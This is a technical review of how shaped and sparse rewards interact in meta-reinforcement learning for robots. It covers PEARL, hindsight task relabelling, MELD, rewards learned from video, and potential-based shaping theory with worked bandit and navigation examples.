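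If the encoder received sparse rewards throughout, it had the same kind of input at meta-testing as in training, and could have learned during training how to interpret a zero reward. If the context contains a visit to the left end of the arc that earned nothing, for example, the goal is more likely to be further right. The critic predicts a return that depends on the distance to the goal, so its error will be smaller on average if z represents a goal in that direction. The critic's gradient therefore trains the encoder to infer this from the zero, even though the critic itself learns from the dense reward. The semicircle result would then support the useful but modest conclusion that a policy trained to minimise distance also does well when only arrival counts.

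The transfer would be more remarkable if the encoder received dense rewards during meta-training. A dense reward is zero only at the goal, so the encoder would treat each zero in a failed test episode as evidence that the goal was where the robot had just been. Multiplying the corresponding distributions would put the belief somewhere along the path already travelled, and the next draw would tend to send the robot back there. A network could also respond to such unfamiliar inputs in other ways.

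PEARL's quick adaptation fits better with an encoder that received sparse rewards, but later descriptions do not settle whether it did. Packer and colleagues equated their dense-trained version with the procedure of Rakelly and colleagues and wrote that it never trained on the sparse reward. Taken literally, this means that the encoder also received dense rewards. But the remark comes in a discussion of the objective, and it would be true of the objective even if the context contained sparse rewards.

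The semicircle result is therefore strong evidence that an agent can benefit from a dense training objective and still adapt to a sparse reward, but weaker evidence that an agent can learn to interpret dense rewards and then adapt when rewards are sparse.

### Turning failures into successes

Relabelling was first used with agents that know their goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on a robot arm that had to push, slide, or pick up and place objects with only a binary reward for success. If the arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the algorithm replaces the intended goal in the stored experience with the place the block reached and recomputes the reward. The attempt becomes an example of how to reach that place, so the agent can learn from it even if it has never reached its assigned goal.

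Packer and colleagues applied hindsight relabelling to meta-RL and called the method hindsight task relabelling. When a robot misses its goal on the semicircle, the method can relabel its path as a success in a task whose goal is where the robot ended up. Relabelling happens only during meta-training, so the agent adapts to new tasks in the usual way.

Hindsight relabelling is harder in meta-RL because the agent does not know its goal and has to infer it from a batch of experience. In ordinary hindsight replay, each transition can have its own goal because the policy receives that goal as an input. Suppose a meta-learner also gave separate goals to two episodes, one in which the robot walked east and one in which it walked north. Both episodes would then contain rewards, but in different places. The encoder would have to find a single task that explained both, and PEARL's product of distributions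 would put it somewhere between them, where the robot had never been.

Giving both episodes the same new goal makes the batch consistent but leaves little reward in it. If the goal is where the eastward walk ended, the northward walk still earns nothing. A buffer from early in training contains many walks that miss the chosen goal, so most rewards in a batch would again be zero.

Single episode relabelling, the simpler of the two strategies that Packer and colleagues tested, avoids both problems by using only one episode at a time.

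1. The meta-learner picks one stored episode.
2. It chooses a state that the agent reached in that episode and makes it the goal of a new task.
3. It draws a batch of transitions from the same episode and recomputes all their rewards for the new task.
4. It uses these transitions both as context and to train the actor and critic.

The last step departs from PEARL, which usually samples the two batches separately. When the experimenters took the context from one relabelled episode and the actor and critic's batch from the whole buffer, the context contained plenty of reward and the other batch often contained almost none. The encoder could then identify the task, but the actor and critic had no successful behaviour to learn from.

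The alternative strategy, episode clustering, relabels experience as it comes in. It divides the space into cells and keeps a buffer for each cell, storing the episodes that reached it as if they came from one task. During training, one of these buffers sometimes replaces a real task's buffer. Batches can then combine several episodes, with fewer duplicate transitions. Clustering performed about as well as using single episodes but required more tuning, including of the balance between successful and exploratory episodes in each buffer.

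*Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also built a relabelling method on PEARL, because PEARL can reuse old data and explores by posterior sampling. Reuse matters because relabelling changes stored experience, and an algorithm that learns only from data collected by its current policy cannot use that experience without further corrections.

### The same algorithm under three signals

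Packer and colleagues used the point robot, the wheeled robot and the four-legged ant, with 100 training tasks and 100 test tasks each. They made all three environments harder than the earlier versions so that random movement would rarely reach a reward. For the wheeled robot and the ant, they made only the goal reward sparse. They kept the penalties for effort and contact and the bonus for survival, none of which indicates where the goal is.

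In the main point-robot experiments, the goals were 2 units from the start. With goals 1 unit away, PEARL could still learn from the sparse reward alone.

Doubling the distance to the goal has such a large effect because random movement reaches the farther goal much less often. A robot that takes 100 steps of length 0.1 in random directions ends within 0.2 of a given goal about once in 70 episodes if the goal is 1 unit away, and about once in 1,300 if it is 2 units away. Both rates are higher if we also count episodes in which the robot passes the goal on the way. Shaping was thus useful but not essential on the easier version of the task and nearly essential on the harder one, at least for PEARL and within the training time allowed.

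The results were similar in all three environments. PEARL trained on the sparse reward alone learned no reasonable strategy in the time the dense-trained version and the version with relabelling took to converge. In plots of 300 episodes before any adaptation, it wandered near the starting point, while the other two spread out towards the region that contained the goals. Those two performed about equally well on unseen tasks with the sparse reward.

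In these three environments, training on the dense, distance-based reward did not visibly hurt performance on the sparse tasks. If it had made PEARL explore much worse, the version trained with relabelling should have performed better than the one trained on distance.

Both versions of PEARL explore by posterior sampling, so neither can change its plan within an episode in response to a reward. A robot that follows the arc until it finds the goal must be able to do this. The two versions' equal scores show that shaping does little harm relative to what PEARL can achieve, but not that either version explores as well as possible. Shaping could do more harm to an algorithm that learns its search strategy from reward.

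The comparison also slightly favours relabelling, because the experimenters tried five relabelling rates and reported the best, while keeping PEARL's other settings fixed for all versions. The extra tuning is unlikely to explain why some versions succeeded and others failed, but it could matter to a claim that two successful versions perform equally well. The averages come from five runs.

Relabelling also requires information that an agent training on the plain sparse reward lacks. Recomputing rewards for a new goal requires the rule for how reward depends on the state and the goal. In a navigation task, someone who can write down that rule can usually write down the distance to the goal too. Relabelling has a greater advantage over a distance-based reward when distance is misleading. If a wall separates the robot from its goal, a reward equal to minus the distance encourages the robot to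 walk up to the wall. With relabelling, any path round the wall is still a correct example of how to reach the place where the path ends.

### How much to relabel

The share of relabelled batches, set by K, has a large effect on the result, but the paper's printed algorithm and its text define K in opposite ways. The algorithm relabels a batch if a random number between 0 and 1 is at least K, so a K of 0.1 would relabel 90% of batches. The text defines K as the probability of relabelling, so the same value would relabel 10%.

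The text's reading of K fits the other evidence. Packer and colleagues describe a K of 0.1 as far less relabelling than in ordinary hindsight replay. They also propose lowering K to zero to end relabelling, which under the printed rule would relabel everything.

On this reading, relabelling 10% or 30% of batches usually worked best, whereas Andrychowicz and colleagues had found rates of 80% or 90% best for agents that are given their goals. The rates differ because relabelling changes the set of training tasks. An agent that is given its goal can learn to reach extra goals without changing what it should do about the original ones, but a meta-RL agent has to guess its goal and bases those guesses on the tasks it has trained on.

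Early in training, the agent does not get far, so its hindsight goals lie close to the start, but they provide the only reward available. As the agent learns to reach them, it travels further, and its later hindsight goals move outwards until it begins to find the true ones. In the experiments, the average hindsight goal approached the true distance of 2 units with 10% or 30% relabelling, but settled at about 0.5 with 50% or 80%.

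A feedback loop probably explains the difference. Relabelling puts new goals where the agent has been, and the agent then returns there because it has learned to expect goals there. If most batches come from relabelled tasks, the agent can earn plenty of reward without going far from the start. Batches from the real tasks counteract this once they contain some reward, because the agent can then learn from them that the true goals are further out.

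Even a small share of false goals can slow the search. With goals on a semicircle of radius 2 and a reward radius of 0.2, sixteen stops cover the arc, so a robot that picks one at random in each episode needs sixteen episodes on average to find the right one. If half its draws of z lead to places where no real goal lies, it needs thirty-two episodes on average.

Packer and colleagues suggested two remedies. The meta-learner can relabel experience only from tasks in which the agent has never received a reward, so relabelling stops by itself as the agent begins to succeed. Alternatively, it can gradually reduce K to zero, so that training ends on the true distribution of tasks. They needed neither remedy for their own results but expected both to be useful in other environments.

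Shaping and relabelling therefore introduce different errors, because a shaped reward changes what counts as success in the right tasks, while relabelling keeps the sparse reward but adds tasks that the agent will never face. Lowering K to zero removes the added tasks in the last phase of training, much as switching from the dense to the sparse reward would remove the error from shaping.

A harder limit is that relabelling needs a way to get from a state or an episode to a task in which it would count as a success. This is trivial for navigation, because every position can be a goal. Packer and colleagues contrast navigation with a task in which a robot has to retrieve an object from a drawer and receives a reward only at the end. An untrained robot may wave its arm without touching the drawer. Relabelling that experience as success at moving the arm to some position would teach the robot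 little about opening drawers. Someone might have to define intermediate tasks by hand, which brings back much of the work that relabelling was meant to save. Packer and colleagues suggest that inverse RL, which infers a reward function from behaviour, could find suitable tasks for such episodes, but they leave this to future work.

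## MELD: keeping the shaped reward out of the robot's inputs

A robot plugging in an Ethernet cable gets a success signal only when the plug makes the right electrical connection, which an untrained arm will almost never achieve by accident. Zhao and colleagues wanted a robot that could do this from camera images, within two episodes at a new port. Like the earlier studies, they used a distance-based reward in meta-training, but they also specified which parts of the system received it, which descriptions of PEARL don't specify. In the final MELD agent, the network that infers the task receives only the sparse reward in both meta-training and meta-testing.

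### State and task in one belief

A single camera image does not show how fast an object is moving or how much a mug weighs. A latent state model handles this by summarising the history of images and actions in a hidden variable zₜ, which it updates at every step. MELD treats the task as another thing the images do not show. It builds on SLAC, an existing latent state model, and the main change is that it infers zₜ from rewards as well as images.

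The model has three parts. An inference network computes a distribution over zₜ from the new image xₜ, the new reward rₜ, the previous action and the previous z. A dynamics network predicts zₜ from only the previous action and the previous z. Two decoders reconstruct the image and the reward from zₜ. Training improves the reconstructions and penalises differences between the inference network's distribution and the dynamics network's prediction.

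The actor and critic take the resulting belief as input. Unlike in PEARL, no gradients flow back from them into the network that infers the belief. A reward can therefore change what the belief represents only through the model's inputs and targets, or through the experience the agent collects.

Zhao and colleagues first tested MELD with dense rewards throughout, on four simulated problems with 30 training tasks and 10 test tasks each. MELD performed best on all four and was the only method to fully solve three of them: running at a target speed, inserting a peg into the right box, and putting a mug of unknown weight on a shelf. SLAC, which did not take rewards as input, settled on an average motion, such as reaching towards the middle of the possible goals.

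### Two agents, trained in turn

For sparse rewards, Zhao and colleagues added a second round of training, which they describe in an appendix. Let r be the sparse reward and r̃ the shaped one.

1. A first agent trains with r̃ everywhere: as an input to its belief, as the value its reward decoder must predict, and as the reward in its critic's target.
2. The experimenters add this agent's experience to the replay buffer of a second agent.
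3. The second agent's inference network receives r, but its reward decoder still has to predict r̃.
4. The second agent's critic also trains on r̃.
5. At meta-testing, the second agent updates its belief from images and r, and acts on it. It no longer needs the reward decoder or the critic, so nobody has to measure r̃.

The second agent's latent state model maximises

E[ Σₜ log p(xₜ | zₜ) + log p(r̃ₜ | zₜ) ] − KL( q(z₁ | x₁, r₁) ‖ p(z₁) ) − Σₜ₌₂ KL( q(zₜ | xₜ, rₜ, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ),

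where q is the inference network and p stands for the decoders and the dynamics. The loss is the negative of this expression. The first two terms measure how well the model reconstructs the image and predicts the shaped reward. The KL terms keep the belief close to a standard normal distribution at the first step and to the predicted dynamics afterwards. The only change from the original objective is that the reward decoder's target is r̃ while the inference network still receives r.

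That change makes the prediction much harder. If the decoder had to reproduce r, the inference network could pass along the reward it had just received, which would nearly always be zero. To predict r̃, the model has to estimate how far the hand is from a goal it isn't given. If all the buttons look alike, the images don't show which one is the goal, so the belief has to record which buttons the robot has already tried.

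Suppose three buttons stand in a row, 10 cm apart, and the robot's hand is at the left one. If each button is equally likely to be the goal, the distance to the goal is 0, 10 or 20 cm. The best prediction is 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 8.2 cm. If the robot presses the left button and gets no reward, only 10 and 20 cm remain, and the standard deviation falls to 5 cm. If it then presses the middle button and again gets no reward, the goal must be 10 cm to the right. Each failure therefore improves the prediction of r̃, so training encourages the model to remember the failures.

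### One button at a time

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm facing a panel of buttons, where the panel's position and the correct button changed between tasks. The first agent went straight to the correct button because the distance-based reward almost immediately revealed its location. The second agent visited different buttons until it found the correct one, then returned directly to it in the next episode.

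The second agent cannot have learned this search by copying the experience in its buffer. In the first agent's episodes, the arm moves directly to one button or another, for reasons that cannot be inferred from the sparse reward. An agent that imitated these episodes would pick a button more or less at random. The first agent's data provide examples of success, but the second agent has to collect most of its experience of failure itself.

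Zhao and colleagues also plotted the second agent's predictions of r̃ during a test. Both the error and the predicted variance stayed high until the arm pressed the right button, and were very low in the next episode. This is good evidence that the belief retains information from a success, but less clear evidence that it narrows after each failure, as it would in the three-button example. On this problem, MELD was the only method that could press the right button within two episodes, but it differs from PEARL and RL² also in how it processes images and how often it updates its belief.

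The difference between these agents is clearer in the semicircle task. MELD received images and a reward that was zero except at the goal. It learned to follow the arc until it found the goal, usually within 10 to 20 steps, and in its second episode it went directly there. PEARL and MAESN may need several episodes to find the goal because they commit to one guess per episode.

If the robot has time for only one stop, a distance-based objective favours waiting at the arc's centre of gravity. MELD trained its critic on such an objective, but the robot still searched, probably because it had enough time. For example, if the arc is a semicircle of radius 1 and the robot moves one unit of distance per unit of time, an episode of 4.1 time units is long enough to sweep the whole arc. A robot that waits at the centre of gravity in two such episodes accumulates a total distance penalty of about 6.2.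 A robot that sweeps the arc accumulates about 2.5 on average before it finds the goal, and another 0.5 when it walks directly there in the second episode. Searching therefore incurs about half the penalty, even though the objective counts only distance.

### The Ethernet cable

The real-robot experiment used a small five-joint arm, a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The training reward penalised the distance and the difference in angle between the object in the gripper and its goal position. Training covered 20 tasks and took 8 hours, or 80,000 time steps. The robot then faced 10 new tasks with the sparse reward and succeeded in 90% of attempts.

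Success meant fully inserting the cable into the correct port. With three rounds of evaluation per task, 90% corresponds to 27 successes in 30 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%, so the robot clearly learned to insert the cable, but its exact reliability is uncertain.

The tasks varied within narrow limits. Motors rotated the router within a 16-degree range and moved it within a 2 cm range, and the correct port also differed between tasks. The robot could see where the router was through its cameras, so it had less to discover by trial and error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the recipe works on real hardware than that it produces extensive searches. The button and semicircle experiments are better tests of extensive search.

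### Which use of the shaped reward matters

For its second agent, MELD uses the shaped reward to produce useful starting data, as a prediction target, and to train the critic. Zhao and colleagues' ablations varied the number of training tasks, the amount of data between updates and the size of the latent variable, but did not remove these uses of the shaped reward one at a time. They also describe how the two agents' searches differ without scoring how well each explores.

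Three more agents would show what each use of the shaped reward contributes: one that starts without the first agent's data, one that predicts r instead of r̃, and one that trains its critic on r. The third would matter most for the transfer of exploration, because its policy would be trained to maximise the reward used at test time. But it might fail to learn, since its critic would again depend on finding successes.

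In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) later took a similar approach, giving the network that adapts to a task only sparse rewards while the outer loop maximised shaped ones. Their network reads the history of states, actions and sparse rewards and produces a new reward at each step, rather than an action. These new rewards then train a randomly initialised policy on the task.

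The experiments used Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with only 4,000 steps of training per task, or eight episodes. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often at reaching a goal, closing a door and pressing a button than policies trained directly on the hand-designed shaped reward. Policies trained on the sparse reward made little or no progress. The learned reward worked as well for new goals as for the training goals, but success was considerably lower on different kinds of tasks, such as opening a drawer after training on other manipulations.

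These results support keeping the shaped reward out of the inputs, and they show that the idea works without MELD's latent state model. They still do not separate the effect of the shaped objective from the effect of meta-training, because Pappalardo and colleagues left meta-training with only sparse rewards to future work.

### Taking the shaped reward out of the critic

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, ran some of the comparisons that the MELD study lacks, although with agents that learn a single driving task. In a simulator, they trained a "teacher" on a dense reward computed from lane position, heading, speed and progress. They then trained a "student" whose latent state model had to match the teacher's. The student's actor and critic used only a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the dense reward could influence the student's latent state model but not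 its objective.

They also tested agents trained on the sparse reward alone, with and without hindsight experience replay. The table gives the average success rates over three training runs.

| Training | Lane following, training routes | Lane following, new routes | Overtaking, training routes | Overtaking, new routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward (teacher) | 69.5% | 40.3% | 95.3% | 0.2% |
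| Sparse reward | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sparse reward and hindsight replay | 66.3% | 45.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Sparse reward and teacher's model (student) | 92.5% | 49.5% | 93.2% | 6.2% |
| Sparse reward, hindsight replay and teacher's model | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model shaped by the dense reward was thus enough to get sparse-reward training started, even with no dense reward in the critic. Plausibly, then, much of MELD's benefit comes from its prediction target. However, the student benefited from the teacher's training as well as its own, so it drew on more experience than the agent trained only on the sparse reward.

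The improvement on new routes is modest in absolute terms. For overtaking, the student's success rate is 27 times the teacher's, but it still fails in about 15 of 16 attempts. For lane following, hindsight replay without a teacher comes within about four percentage points of the student's success rate. Training failed when the two methods were combined, so the benefits of two remedies for sparse rewards do not necessarily add up. The drivers are also given their goal, so the experiment does not test whether an agent learns to search for an unknown one.

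### When nobody can measure the distance

MELD suits robots that are trained in a laboratory where researchers can measure the distance to the goal, then deployed where they can't. The Ethernet experiment needed a known goal position for every training task and a motorised rig to change the tasks without human help. Zhao and colleagues said their approach was limited because shaped rewards can be difficult to define and measure, and suggested learning from demonstrations or language instead.

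Simulators already contain the position of every object, so they need no physical instruments to measure it. *RARM* (2026), a method for learning rewards from images, describes designing rewards with such privileged information as one of the established routes to real robots. The robot then has to cope with the differences between simulation and reality. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*, meta-training took place in a low-fidelity simulation and the real arm adapted in under 20 trials, but this still required designing a family of simulated tasks that covered the real ones.

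Demonstrations can remove the need to explore. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2021) used a binary reward for insertion and gave the task encoder human demonstrations in place of the robot's own attempts. They trained on stored data from 11 plugs and sockets, with about 20 demonstrations each, and fine-tuned the policy on the real robot if the demonstrations were not enough. The policy reached 100 successes in 100 attempts on all 13 test tasks, within 30 minutes of adaptation. This result is better than MELD's, but the problem is different because a person has to show the robot each new task.

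Several methods learn a dense reward from successes and failures. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to tell successful episodes from failed ones, and rewards the robot for states and actions typical of success. Fine-tuning was faster with this reward than with the sparse reward, on both simulated and real robots. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead estimates the probability of eventual success at each step, and reports gains of 5.4% to 13.8% over the initial policy on simulated manipulation tasks.

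Both methods improve existing policies. A classifier can spread the credit for a rare success over the steps that led to it, but it cannot produce the first success, because it needs successes to learn from. Such rewards would help a meta-learner that starts from random behaviour only after something else had got training started.

### Rewards from video

Vision-language models, which compare images or video with text, can provide a dense reward before any success. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, film a simulated robot from several angles and score how well each video matches a sentence such as "a robot gripper pulling a stick". From pairs of videos, they train a function f that estimates how relevant each state is to the task. Its values lie between −1 and 1. The agent's reward is

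r(s) + w · E[ log σ( f(s) − f(s′) ) ],

where r is the task reward, w sets the weight of the visual term, and σ is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The states s′ come from the ten best-matching sequences found so far.

Luo and colleagues designed the visual term to fade as the robot's behaviour approaches these reference sequences. On a simulated sitting task, its average size near the end of successful episodes fell to about 23% of its value early in training. But when f(s) equals f(s′), the term is still log ½, or about −0.69, and a small increase in f(s) raises the reward more than half as fast as it does in the least relevant states. The visual term can therefore still influence which behaviour scores best.

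In their main experiments, the agents also received ordinary task rewards. For a sparse version of ten Meta-World tasks, Luo and colleagues kept only the success signal and the visual term. The average success rate was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for an agent trained on Meta-World's dense rewards without the visual term. Results varied greatly between tasks. The sparse-reward agent reached 0.90 on hammering, compared with 0.20 for the dense-reward agent, but 0.00 on pushing a block backwards, compared with 0.60. It also scored zero on three other tasks, while three easy tasks reached 1.00 under every reward.

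No agent used the success signal alone, so the hammer result could come from adding the visual term, removing a poor dense reward, or both. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) includes this control in its design, running the same learning algorithm on Meta-World with sparse, hand-written dense, and vision-based rewards. Visual similarity also seems a poor substitute for a success signal. When Luo and colleagues trained humanoid robots on the visual term alone, average returns stayed below 8 on all four tasks tested, compared with more than 500 for the ordinary task reward.

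MVR trains a separate agent for each task, and its text describes an activity without identifying a hidden goal. For MELD's panel of buttons, a sentence about pressing a button would fit a press of any button, so the text would have to name the right one and the vision model would have to tell it apart from the others. If the model could do this, its score might replace distance as the prediction target and the critic's reward. The robot would still receive only the success signal and have to find the button for itself.

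## A two-armed bandit and the conditions under which shaping keeps exploration optimal

In the experiments with MAESN, PEARL and MELD, agents trained on a shaped reward later explored well under a sparse one. Each result holds for particular robots and rewards. A more general theorem shows that one form of shaping never changes which way of exploring is best, whatever the tasks. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it for single tasks in 1999. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended it to meta-RL in *BAMDP Shaping* and tested it on a gambling problem small enough to check by hand.

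### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

Extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong behavior even when there is only one task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent riding a bicycle for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

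Ng and colleagues prevented this by charging the agent for progress it loses. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

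Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only those two remain. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the agent has no influence over that. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this is true however the environment responds to actions.

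Suppose a robot stands 10 units from a goal, Φ is minus the distance to the goal, and γ is 0.99. A step of one unit towards the goal earns an extra reward of 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, while standing still for one step earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. Standing still has no advantage over walking, because the discounted total of extra reward is 10 whether the robot walks to the goal or stands still for ever, which earns 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The two behaviours differ only in when the robot receives that extra reward.

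By the converse of the 1999 theorem, no other extra reward based on the state, the action and the next state is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma warns that this does not rule out all other shaping. A different extra reward can still be harmless in an environment with suitable structure, but someone has to show that it is harmless in that particular case.

### The last potential

Meta-RL experiments use episodes that end, so the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change which policy is optimal. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is 0, the shaped returns are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds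 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the agent ran out of time. The same state can keep its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it mid-episode. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step, but the sum of shaping rewards then ends in γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1}), which still depends on the agent's choices.

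### From states to histories

An agent that doesn't know its task has to base its decisions on everything it has experienced. Lidayan and colleagues describe its situation as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. A BAMDP state consists of the agent's physical state and its entire history h of states, actions and rewards. The reward for an action is the average of its rewards under the possible tasks, weighted by the agent's belief in each task after that history.

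A policy for a BAMDP picks an action for every possible history, so it is a complete strategy for exploring and learning. Its expected return is the reward the agent earns while it is still learning, averaged over the task distribution. The policy that maximizes this return therefore explores Bayes-optimally.

The potential can now depend on the history as well as the state. It might count the different places the agent has visited, for example. The extra reward at step t is

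F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

and Lidayan and colleagues proved that this form is both sufficient and necessary for safety. If the extra reward has this form, every agent that explores optimally under the shaped reward also explores optimally under the true one. If it does not, some environment exists in which the shaped reward selects a worse agent.

The proof of sufficiency uses the same cancellation as before and gives E[G′] = E[G] − φ(h₀), where G is the true return and G′ the shaped one. The paper proves necessity with a counterexample. It derives a candidate potential from the extra reward and finds a step where the two differ by Δ. It then builds an environment with a single choice between two actions, where one has the higher true return by Δ/2 and the other has the higher shaped return by the same margin.

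This counterexample contains only one task, which the agent knows. It shows that no other kind of shaping is safe in every environment, but not that a distance reward will mislead any particular robot. MELD trained its agent's critic on a distance reward, and the agent still learned to search the semicircle.

The theorem also assumes that only the meta-learner receives the extra reward, so the history contains only true rewards. Lidayan and colleagues reason that the extra reward is known in advance and so should not count as evidence about the task. That is correct when φ depends only on the history, but the distance to a hidden goal also depends on where the goal is. As on the semicircle, an agent that observed a reward based on this distance would not need to search. MELD's second agent satisfies this condition because it received only the sparse reward as input, while an RL² agent that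 reads a dense reward at every step does not.

A designer who knows the goal can still use the distance to it as a potential, provided the agent never observes the shaped reward. Over a trial, the shaping terms cancel to leave minus the potential at the start. This number differs between tasks, but the agent's behaviour doesn't affect it, so its average over the task distribution is constant.

In meta-RL, the sum runs over a whole trial, which may contain several episodes, and the potential must be zero when the trial ends. Lidayan and colleagues object to an earlier method that cancelled all extra rewards at the end of each episode, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. Cancelling them there is still safe, but it removes any extra reward for information that is only useful later. If the potential depends on position, it can also change between episodes,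 when the environment moves the robot back to its starting place without the robot taking a step. If the program doesn't add the potential difference for this jump to the reward, the terms on either side of the jump do not cancel, and the potential must be zero at the end of every episode.

### Ten pulls on two arms

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that give rewards at random. In every task, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent has 10 pulls and is not told which arm is which. It is a recurrent network that observes which arm it last pulled, whether that pull was rewarded, and how many pulls remain. The meta-learner is A2C, which trains a policy together with a value estimate.

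The experimenters measured regret, the expected payout an agent gives up by not always pulling the better arm. An agent that picks at random has a regret of 4. Without shaping, the agents at first switched between arms too often and only gradually learned to settle on one. The experimenters therefore encouraged settling by using the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid as the potential. They compared training without shaping, with the potential difference as the extra reward, and with the count itself as the extra reward, using 10 random seeds for each.

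The agents reached low regret sooner with the potential difference and still converged to the optimal strategy. With the raw count, they learned to stick too firmly to the first winning arm and never reached the optimal regret.

To see why the failure occurs, suppose the first pull wins and the next two pulls of the same arm lose. A win is nine times as likely on the good arm as on the bad one, and a loss is nine times as likely on the bad arm. The odds that this is the good arm therefore go from 1:1 to 9:1, back to 1:1, and then to 1:9. Pulling it again gives an average reward of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while switching gives 0.82.

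A bonus of 1 for pulling the first winner raises the value of staying to 1.18, so the agent stays. It keeps staying after more losses, because even if the arm were known to be bad, staying would be worth 1.1 and switching 0.9. As the paper describes it, the bonus in the experiment was even stronger. The agent received the running count at every pull, so one more pull of the first winner raised that bonus and all later ones by 1.

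The potential difference uses the same count, with a discount factor of 0.8 to match A2C's. After three pulls of the winning arm, the count is 3. Staying earns an extra reward of 0.8 × 4 − 3 = 0.2 and switching earns 0.8 × 3 − 3 = −0.6, so staying still looks better by 0.8. However, the higher count from staying lowers the extra reward by 0.2 on each of pulls 5 to 9 and by 1 on pull 10, where the potential drops to zero. Discounted back to the fourth pull, these reductions are 0.54 and 0.26, which add up to exactly 0.8, so over the whole trial staying and switching differ only in their payouts.

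Setting the final potential to zero, which the paper describes in an appendix, is essential here. If the count remained after the tenth pull, choosing the first winner on that pull would earn 0.8 more in extra reward than switching. Switching would raise the expected payout by at most 0.8, and by less if the agent had any doubt. The agent would therefore end every trial by pulling the first winner, whatever it had seen.

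According to the same appendix, the experimenters rescaled neither bonus because both were already of the same order of magnitude as the payouts. That description understates the raw count, which can reach 10 on a single pull and 55 over a trial, while the payouts can total at most 10. A flat bonus below 0.64 per pull would have been harmless in this bandit, because the two arms' expected payouts differ by at least 0.64 unless the evidence is exactly balanced. The potential difference has the advantage of being safe at any scale, so the designer doesn't have to know the threshold.

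The task also limited the lasting harm. An optimal agent has an average regret of about 0.62, of which 0.4 comes from the blind first pull. An agent that switches after each loss until its first win, then never switches again, has an average regret of about 0.90. It does badly only in the roughly 6% of tasks where the bad arm wins first.

Choosing 0.1 and 0.9 also removes the usual conflict between exploring and collecting reward. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, a win on one arm is as informative as a loss on the other. The agent learns the same amount from either arm, so the best strategy is always to pull the one that currently looks better. The experiment is good evidence that a potential difference leaves the optimum unchanged, but it does not test whether shaping can teach an agent to give up immediate reward for information.

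### Three goals and one guess

An invented example shows what the theorem implies for distance rewards like the one MAESN trained on. A robot starts at 0 on a line. The goal is at −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the robot can go to only one place before the trial ends.

Guessing the centre gives an expected distance from the goal of 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8 and a success probability of 0.2. Guessing an end gives an expected distance of 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 and a success probability of 0.4. The centre is therefore the better guess when the reward is minus the distance, but an end is better under the sparse reward, which is the same conflict as on the semicircle.

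The meta-learner now maximises the sparse reward (1 for success) plus a potential difference, where Φ is minus twice the distance. With γ = 1, the expected totals are as follows.

| What the meta-learner maximises | Guess the centre | Guess an end |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Minus the distance | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Success plus potential difference, final potential left in place | 0.2 | 0.0 |
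| Success plus potential difference, final potential set to zero | 1.8 | 2.0 |

When Φ is minus twice the distance and the final potential is left in place, the shaped reward favours the wrong guess. If Φ is minus the distance, the two guesses tie, and with a smaller weight the shaped reward favours the end, the correct guess. Setting the final potential to zero restores the true difference of 0.2 at any weight.

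It also removes all guidance from this example, because the robot now earns the same extra 1.6 on average whichever place it picks. In a longer episode, steps towards the goal would earn larger extra rewards, but the last step would cancel the difference. Within one task, all failed episodes from the same starting point would end with the same return.

This is a serious limitation for the problem that led researchers to shape rewards. When every episode in a batch fails, the returns are still all equal, so a policy gradient that weights each episode by its whole return provides no learning signal. MAESN's distance reward got training started by giving near misses a higher return than distant ones, which shaping by potential differences cannot do when the final potential is zero.

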